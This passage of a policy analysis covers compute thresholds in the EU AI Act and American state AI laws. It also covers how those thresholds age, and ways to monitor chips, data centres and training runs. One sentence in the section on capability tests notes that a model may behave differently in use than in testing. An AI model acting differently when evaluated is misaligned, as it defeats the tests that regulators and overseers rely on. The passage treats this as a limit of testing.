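Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger that fits the purpose of the rule, then checking when anyone can first measure it, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can confirm the result. The table applies these tests to the main candidate triggers.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Cost of measuring | Outside check | Fit with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
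| Training compute | Before training | Low | Possible through data-centre operators | Rough |
| Tested capability | After training | High, with little agreement on methods | Possible for anyone who can run the model | Close, for dangers that the tests cover |
| Spending on one model | Roughly, before training | Low, but depends on accounting | Possible through audits | Rough |
| Developer's revenue | After the previous financial year | Very low | Usually easy | Weak, but shows who can afford to comply |
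| Number of users | After release | Low for an online service, high for an open-weight model | Difficult for open-weight models | Close for dependence, poor for rare misuse |
| Developer's total spending on AI | Before training | Moderate | Possible through audits | Rough, but covers unreleased work |

Training compute has a large advantage as a threshold because developers have to budget for it before training begins. They therefore know in advance that a duty will apply, and officials can require precautions during training, such as protection against theft. A rule about the choice of training data would achieve little if a developer learned only after release that it had to comply.

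Tested capability is closer than training compute to what governments worry about. If the worry is cyber attacks, a model's success at finding software flaws is more relevant than the number of operations used to train it. But test results arrive late, and experts still disagree about which tests to trust. A single compute threshold can't suit every kind of model, because different kinds need very different amounts of compute. AlphaFold 2, the protein model, used far less than a thousandth of the compute at which several American laws begin to apply.

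Bommasani and colleagues advise against setting the threshold by general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built a very influential model with a small staff, while a huge retailer that was only trying out AI would exceed most size thresholds. A threshold based on AI spending would exclude the retailer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies, for example those that spend heavily on AI research, instead of individual models. Duties would then cover experiments and unreleased systems, and nobody would have to decide where one training run ends and the next begins. But a company with a small budget could copy a dangerous capability and escape the rule.

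Outside checks matter because a company that decides for itself whether a law applies may decide that it doesn't. New York City requires employers to publish audits of some automated hiring tools, but gives them much discretion over whether the law covers their tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. Many of the others may have had good reasons for not publishing one, but outsiders could not tell whether they did.

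### The thresholds in current law

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to report on models above that level, or above 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order also covered cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that size running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days. President Trump has since revoked the order, but state legislators have kept the 10<sup>26</sup> figure.

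The table shows the laws and bills that followed. It draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, provides the details of the Michigan and Massachusetts bills.

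| Law or bill | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | In force |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force |
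| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, and yearly revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same two levels as California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Same two levels as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Disclosure statements from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
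| Michigan's H.B. 4668 | More than $5 million of compute on one model and $100 million on all models in 12 months | Safety framework, risk assessment, outside evaluation | Bill, at an early stage in June 2026 |
| Massachusetts' S. 2630 | Same compute and revenue figures as California | Safety framework, risk assessment | Bill, at an early stage in June 2026 |

California's SB 53 places lighter duties on developers with revenue of $500 million or less, although CSIS describes it as covering only those above that figure. A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to report critical incidents but wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. The duties can also begin before the model exists, because a company qualifies as a frontier developer once it has started a training run and intends to pass the compute threshold.

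New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note. An earlier version required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement after strong opposition. Illinois kept the audit requirement, and its General Assembly also barred auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and barred developers from tying auditors' pay to the audit's result.

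The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the developer can argue that the model is an exception. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It may consider the size of the model and its training data, test results and the number of users, including whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use it. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models, from about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, only have to provide technical documentation and a copyright policy.

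The penalties differ far more than the thresholds. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover, or up to $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

The United States had no federal law of this kind in June 2026, when CSIS completed its comparison. In March, the White House had asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which also uses a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and would require developers to take part in a government testing programme.

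Raising the threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> considerably reduces the number of models a law covers. In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10<sup>26</sup> in Epoch AI's data (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. The EU's heaviest duties would therefore apply to about 18 of these models and the state laws to three. The real totals are almost certainly higher. None of the three is from Google or Anthropic, probably because these companies disclose so little.

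### How a fixed number ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two opposite ways. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. The largest training runs also keep growing, so the threshold covers more and more models that are far from the frontier.

A model trained in July 2025 with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is above the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer can match that model with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 14 months, and with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after two years. At the highest published estimate of efficiency gains, 60-fold a year, the required compute falls below the threshold in less than four months.

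The largest known training run in July 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The table assumes the largest run grows fivefold a year, the recent trend, though a chip shortage may slow this growth.

| Date | Compute needed to match the July 2025 model | Largest training run | Largest run compared with the EU line | Largest run compared with the state line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 50 times | 5 times |
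| July 2026 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 250 times | 25 times |
| July 2027 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1,250 times | 125 times |
| July 2028 | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 6,250 times | 625 times |

By July 2028, the EU threshold would cover models with less than a thousandth of the leading model's compute, but it would still not cover a new model as capable as the one it covered in 2025.

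In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast with 90 per cent confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. They also expect each year to add more models than the last. In May 2026 the public count was 18 models above the lower threshold and three above the higher one, far below those ranges. That count leaves out many closed models, so it is weak evidence that the forecast is too high.

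As chips get cheaper, smaller companies will also cross the threshold. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2 and the chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $14 million and 10<sup>26</sup> about $139 million. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, those costs fall to about $2.6 million and $26 million after five years. Even then, the revenue condition in the state laws will exempt most small developers from the heavier duties.

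A threshold set in dollars adjusts automatically for falling chip prices, but it lets the models just below it become more capable faster than a threshold set in compute would. Each year, developers can stay under a $100 million limit while using more compute and better algorithms.

A government worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, should lower the compute threshold as the compute needed for that ability falls. If it is worried about abilities nobody has seen before, it should raise the threshold as frontier models grow, because those abilities will probably appear in frontier models first. Experience can also justify raising the threshold. CSIS suggests that if models at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP go for months without serious incidents, concern may shift to those at 10<sup>27</sup>. No single threshold can serve both purposes for long, and it is very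 hard to update if legislators don't say which purpose it serves.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Researchers argued over compute thresholds before most of these laws existed. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker described the thresholds governments had adopted as shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and developers can improve a model after training in ways that a count of training compute does not include.

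Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but considered it the best available first filter because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders may be able to check it. They wanted high compute to trigger closer scrutiny, but did not think compute alone should determine which precautions a developer must take.

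These positions are largely compatible. Hooker's argument is strongest against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger, which Heim and Koessler did not recommend. They mainly disagree about how many dangerous models a compute filter misses, and that number has grown since 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5.

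Inference compute explains some of the misses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. None of the compute thresholds the paper reviews, in the EU, the United States and Britain, takes inference into account.

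Using a smaller model with more inference compute can keep a developer under a training threshold, but it saves compute overall only if the model gives few enough answers. Suppose the large model uses 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per answer and the small one needs 10<sup>16</sup>. The small model saves about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in training and spends about 10<sup>16</sup> more on each answer, so it uses less compute in total up to about ten billion answers. A public service with a billion questions a day would pass that point in ten days, so its developer would use less compute by training the large model and crossing the threshold. A criminal group that wanted 10,000 answers would use less with the small model. On these numbers, the threshold still works fairly well for mass-market products but poorly for targeted misuse.

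Reusing existing models causes a similar problem. The state laws count the original training run together with any later training by the developer, including reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid the law by calling the last stage of training a separate project. But the laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A small company that downloads a large open-weight model and modifies it with little compute probably doesn't qualify, whatever the modified model can do.

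Legislators have tried to cover models built from larger ones, but have mostly given up. *SB 1047*, the California State Assembly's analysis of a bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, describes a separate threshold of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for modified models. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained on the output of larger ones, with a threshold of $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators dropped this provision because it would miss small, powerful models made by other methods. Counting all the compute used to train the original model would cover more cases, but it would also classify a student who adjusts a large open model for a class project as a frontier developer.

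Hooker was right that the link between compute and capability is unstable, and Heim and Koessler were right that a regulator needs some starting point. Ansari reaches much the same conclusion, calling compute thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Bommasani and colleagues are a little more reserved, saying that a training compute threshold, if a government uses one at all, may work best as an easily applied first filter.

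### Keeping the number up to date

Developers can plan for a fixed number years ahead, and nobody can lobby an agency to change it. It makes sense for a light duty, because covering too many models does little harm. For a heavy duty, judging by the figures above, within two or three years it would probably be a poor match for the models it is meant to cover.

A threshold can instead move with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. But a company's duties would then depend on what its rivals do. If the largest run uses 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> is covered. If a rival then uses 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, an identical model is exempt, though it is no safer. Officials also need to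 know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. They could publish the threshold each January, based on confidential reports from the previous year, so that developers at least know it before they start training.

Another option is to let a regulator revise the compute threshold. Under the version of SB 1047 described in the California State Assembly's analysis, a new state office would have set the threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to change the law. The department must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. New York's regulator must include any recommended updates in its yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so from 2029.

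Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Ansari notes in his paper on hardware that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the number automatically.

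If a legislature takes two years to change a threshold, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold in the meantime and the largest training run grows 25-fold, compared with about 1.7-fold and 2.2-fold if a regulator takes six months. But letting a regulator set the threshold reduces democratic control and means companies need to lobby fewer officials. A legislature could limit these risks by letting the regulator move the threshold only within a set range, such as a factor of ten in either direction.

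Regulators who update the threshold must still decide whether to raise or lower it. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it regularly. By the May 2026 count, this increase would free about 15 of the 18 models from the heaviest duties, unless the Commission designated them individually. That would suit a law aimed at the most advanced models, but it would be a mistake if some of those 15 had dangerous abilities.

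The most promising design combines a compute line with capability tests. Developers whose models exceed a low line must notify the government and run some standard tests, which is cheap, and heavier duties apply only to models that do worryingly well on the tests. Suppose that 100 models exceed the low line and 10 of them are dangerous. If the tests flag 9 of the dangerous models and 5 of the 90 safe ones, the heavier duties apply to 14 models. A high compute line on its own might apply them to 20 models and catch only 6 of the dangerous ones. At $200,000 per model, testing all 100 would cost $20 million.

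This design depends on the quality of the tests, which can miss dangers nobody has thought of. A model may also behave differently in use than in testing. Tests come too late for some precautions, since someone could steal a model before it is tested. A duty to secure a model during training therefore has to depend on something known in advance, in practice compute or spending. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that testing by the American and British government institutes, and the capability limits in companies' own safety frameworks, could help experts agree on which tests to use.

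### Triggers for slow harm

The American state laws leave out slow, diffuse risks almost entirely. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If an AI service gradually cost a million young workers $2,000 each in lost wages, the $2 billion total would not meet this definition, because there would be no single incident and no property damage. The EU's rules are broader, and its code of practice for developers includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

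For this kind of harm, the number of users is a better trigger than compute, because people can't come to depend on a system before they use it. The EU already has a user threshold for online platforms and search engines, which face extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A similar rule for AI services could require developers to share data on which occupations and age groups use their products, and for what. This data would greatly help economists trying to find out whether AI has reduced junior hiring.

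The threshold would have to be low enough to leave time for a response. If a service has 5 million users and doubles every six months, it reaches 10 million after six months and 45 million after about 19. A duty that began at 10 million rather than 45 million would produce about 13 more months of data while the service was still fairly easy to replace. Open-weight models often have no central count of users, so a government would have to survey the organisations that run them, as statisticians already survey employers about jobs.

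## Monitoring chips, data centres and training runs

A threshold is useful only if officials can tell who has crossed it. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

### Why compute is easier to monitor

Data and algorithms are information, so many people can copy and use them at once, and the original owner may never notice. Sastry and colleagues explain that computing hardware is different because it is physical, its power is easy to measure, its owner can keep others from using it, and only a few companies make it.

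A chip can be in only one building at a time, and nobody else can use it while one developer's model is using all of it. Officials can therefore account for chips much as a bank accounts for money. If a manufacturer ships 100,000 chips in a year and registered owners report receiving 92,000, 8,000 are missing and someone has to explain where they went. Data can't be accounted for this way because the number of copies isn't fixed.

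The accounts would show how much computing the chips could do, but not whether or how they were used. The same chips can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or sit idle.

### From the factory to the training run

Each chip has a serial number and a known top speed, so the manufacturer can record exactly how much computing power it has produced. The seller can record the buyer and the destination, but a chip may pass through a server maker and several dealers before it reaches the company that uses it. The data centre's operator knows where the chips are, how they are connected and how much electricity they use. If the operator rents them out, it also knows who pays and for how many hours. Only the developer knows for certain which model the chips trained and what that model can do.

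Barnett thinks governments could track new chips from the factory much more easily than chips that companies have already sold and distributed.

The table compares the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What officials would learn | Cost | Intrusion | Readiness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips, and where | Low for large owners | Low if small owners are exempt | Ready for new chips | Idea; a US bill would allow one for exports |
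| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Low if software is enough | Moderate | In early use | US bill, close to passing |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents large amounts of compute | Moderate | Moderate | Ready at single providers, harder across several | US rule in force for customers from certain countries |
| Reports of training runs | Size and timing of runs, test results | Low | High for trade secrets | Ready | Law in the EU and, in part, some US states; 2024 US federal proposal not in force |
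| Power and satellite records | Where large data centres are | Low | Low | Ready for rough estimates | Researchers already use them |
| Chips that meter their own use | How much work each chip has done | High | Depends on the design | Years away | Idea |

### How many chips a large training run takes

A registry has to exempt small owners, so a government must set the minimum size of chip cluster that owners have to register. That size depends on how many chips a training run needs, which is the run's total compute divided by the compute one chip can perform in the time available.

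A chip with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips to finish in that time. The table shows how this number changes with the length of the run and the speed of the chips.

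| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 96,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 11,000 |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 39,000 | 13,000 | 6,400 | 4,300 |
| 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 19,000 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 2,100 |

A developer willing to train for a long time on fast chips needs only about 2,100 of them to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a rule covering clusters of 10,000 chips or more would soon miss runs it was meant to cover. Registering clusters by their total speed makes more sense. A cluster with a peak speed of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, equal to 10,000 H100s, needs about nine and a half months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Since developers have economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a smaller cluster is unlikely to reach that threshold on its own. The same reasoning gives a cluster equal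 to 1,000 H100s for the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Registration at either level would exempt small users. If a chip costs $30,000, a cluster of 1,000 costs $30 million, so a university department with 50 chips would have nothing to report. The number of registered sites would also be manageable. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for at most 20,000 clusters of 1,000. The real number must be far lower, because some sites hold hundreds of thousands.

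The leading developers would be easy to find even with a much higher threshold. If the largest run in late 2026 used about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, as the growth trend implies, it would have occupied 1.3 million H100-equivalents for 90 days. That is nearly all the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre.

A developer might instead spread a run over several smaller clusters. Barnett considers this one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model without using a large monitored site. Lowering the monitoring threshold makes this harder. To perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in nine months, a developer would need at least 11 clusters of just under 1,000 H100-equivalents, but only two of just under 10,000. Barnett also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual flows of data. Each of these measures would affect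 more people who are doing nothing dangerous, and monitoring internet traffic seems hard to justify unless a government already has good reason to fear such a run.

### Chip registries

In a chip registry, the manufacturer would report each chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped it. Large companies already keep such records for their accounts, so the extra cost would be small. IFP wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, to keep track of sales of American chips. An international registry is still just an idea.

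Smuggled chips are the most serious gap in a chip registry. Barnett points out that they may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. A registry can show that chips are missing, but someone still has to find them. Governments may also refuse to list chips in secret military sites, and other countries cannot easily tell how many those sites hold.

A complete list of AI data centres would be useful to a thief, a spy or an enemy choosing targets. Officials could reduce this risk by storing owners' names separately from locations and publishing only national totals. To check whether anyone could carry out a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, they need to know the size and owner of each large cluster, but not its users' names.

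### Location verification

Location verification checks whether a chip is still in the country its seller shipped it to. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce, and the computer times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is. If the signature is secure, a check is therefore more likely to raise a false alarm about an honest owner than to place a distant chip nearby.

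The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, says location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish central Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which is across a narrow strait. Location verification also can't show who is using the chip.

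The chip industry has questioned whether such checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

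Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the tool also supports attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, work with the tool but lack this feature.

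Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. If each counts as one H100, that is about half a per cent of the total sold by the end of 2025. The company has not said when the requirement begins or exactly how it will locate chips during an audit. The tool shows that tracking can work when customers cooperate, but gives little evidence of how well it would expose smugglers. Some foreign customers may also dislike sending data about their equipment to an American company for use in US government audits.

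The industry opposed the Chip Security Act, which legislators introduced in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor owners' inventories. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, according to people familiar with the talks, the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law at that point, but it will probably become law because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

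In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, examined the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under this version, the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman sensibly argues that some inspections should be unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

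The same version gives the department a year to require basic security mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original bill. If the Act became law in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027, 31 months after the bill was introduced. The department would have two years to assess more advanced mechanisms and another two to require them, so those could take until about the end of 2030.

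### Identity checks on cloud customers

A company doesn't need to own or import chips to train a model, because it can rent them in another country. Banks have to verify who their customers are and where large sums come from, and some researchers want cloud companies to make similar checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for how this could work. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold.

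A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. If the first warning came at a tenth of that, only customers who had used at least 6.9 million chip-hours would be questioned. Someone who rented eight chips for a month would use fewer than 6,000.

Providers already record most of this for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable today. He rates full identity checks as possible in the near term, because one provider cannot see what its customer rents from another. The checks would also miss companies that train models on their own chips. Google, for example, has its own chips and data centres, so requiring cloud companies to report their customers would reveal little about its training runs.

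President Biden's 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require them in January 2024. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from avoiding export controls by renting chips in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, measured at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and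 more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model within a year.

The limit covers linked data centres that share work, so splitting a job between two connected buildings does not avoid it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives honest operators a strong reason to cooperate, but tracing a private company's owners through several countries can be slow and expensive.

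The rule could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and its legal authority to issue the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and supported a bill to give it the power it now claims.

Even if the rule survives, it does not give a general picture of AI training. A data centre has to find out whether a Chinese company ultimately owns its customer, but a British or Brazilian company could rent the same chips and train the same model without triggering the licence requirement.

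### Reports of training runs

The cheapest way for a government to learn about a training run is to require its developer to report it. The EU and several American states already require this, though what developers must report varies widely.

The most detailed American proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Companies would have told BIS every quarter about large training runs and computing clusters, including any planned for the following six months. They would have reported each cluster's location and total computing power, how they protected each model from theft, and how each model did on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. BIS had already collected similar information through a compulsory survey in January 2024. Like the rule on cloud customers, this one was not final when the order behind it ended.

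Six months' notice would have been valuable because officials could have asked about security before a training run started. The burden would have fallen on few companies, but it could have outlasted its purpose. A company that no longer met the conditions could have stopped reporting only after confirming in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed.

The reports would also have contained trade secrets, including plans that could reveal a company's strategy to its rivals. The proposal would have treated all submissions as confidential under existing law. But confidentiality rules do not stop hackers, so a regulator that collects such reports needs security at least as good as the developers'.

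Officials can check developers' reports against other records, such as cloud bills. Suppose a developer reports a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but its cloud provider billed it for 69 million H100-hours. At a normal utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, those hours would amount to between 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The developer may have used the rest for experiments or a failed run, but officials could ask it to explain the difference.

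Software can also help to identify training runs from outside signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites programs that did so with 95 per cent accuracy. If training runs are rare, however, many of the jobs flagged will be false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the program is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It will find 19 of the training runs but also flag 49 other jobs. A flag therefore seems enough to justify asking questions but not imposing a penalty, especially as researchers have not systematically tested these programs against people who try to disguise their work.

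None of this covers what happens after training, when a model may gain abilities by using more inference compute. Ansari, in his later paper on inference, finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 possible ways to govern it, though the technology may not be reliable enough for regulators. Privacy is a bigger problem for inference than for training. Officials can monitor a training run without reading anyone's conversations, but checking individual requests to a model could expose a patient's question about an illness or a company's unpublished accounts. Counting the total compute that each large customer uses would reveal much less about people, but it would miss a dangerous request that took little compute.

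### Electricity and satellite records

A cluster of 32,000 H100s needs roughly 45 megawatts if each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Electricity companies already meter users this large, and satellites can photograph the buildings and detect their heat. These methods cost little and reveal almost nothing about individuals. Researchers have mapped many large data centres without legal powers. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA.

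Electricity records are good for finding large sites and checking what their owners report. If a site registered as having 1,000 chips draws 45 megawatts, the registration is wrong. The records are much less useful for detecting small training runs. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area.

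Regulators also can't tell from electricity use whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation or other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms, and thinks regulators need to know this before they base decisions on it.

### Chips that meter their own use

All the methods so far depend on what owners report or what outsiders can infer. A chip that securely counted its own operations could provide more direct evidence. Ansari describes three designs for such a chip.

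Petrie has proposed spreading about 10,000 security circuits across a chip. Each would check for a valid licence and count down a usage allowance as the chip worked. Each circuit would need 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Someone trying to bypass the licensing would have to defeat many of the circuits, but each would be physically exposed.

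Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a separate guard processor, in a sealed case, that everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through. This design is easier to protect, but a single flaw could defeat it, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip.

The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in H100s. But engineers designed these for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. They could help a cooperative company prove its figures but would be weak evidence against a dishonest one.

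No working prototype of a secure meter exists, according to an assessment that Ansari cites. Another estimate is that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to come into wide use. Ansari thinks the meters could be breakable as long as inspectors could see that somebody had tampered with one, as they can with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

A meter that reports only total computing use can be less intrusive than an inspection, because nobody has to see the owner's data or code. A meter that requires a licence is more worrying, because whoever issues the licences could accidentally shut down a hospital's computers or deliberately shut down those of a political opponent. A government that only wants information should choose a meter that can't shut computers down.

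Older chips would remain unmetered. If every new chip had a meter from now on and the world's computing power tripled each year, unmetered chips would make up only 1/81 of the total after four years. But if the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 still worked, they would be enough for about 600 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at once.

### Summaries of training data

Officials can't count data the way they count chips, so they have to rely on what developers disclose. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name the main public datasets and the web domains they took the most material from. They also have to say whether they used data from their customers or text written by other AI models.

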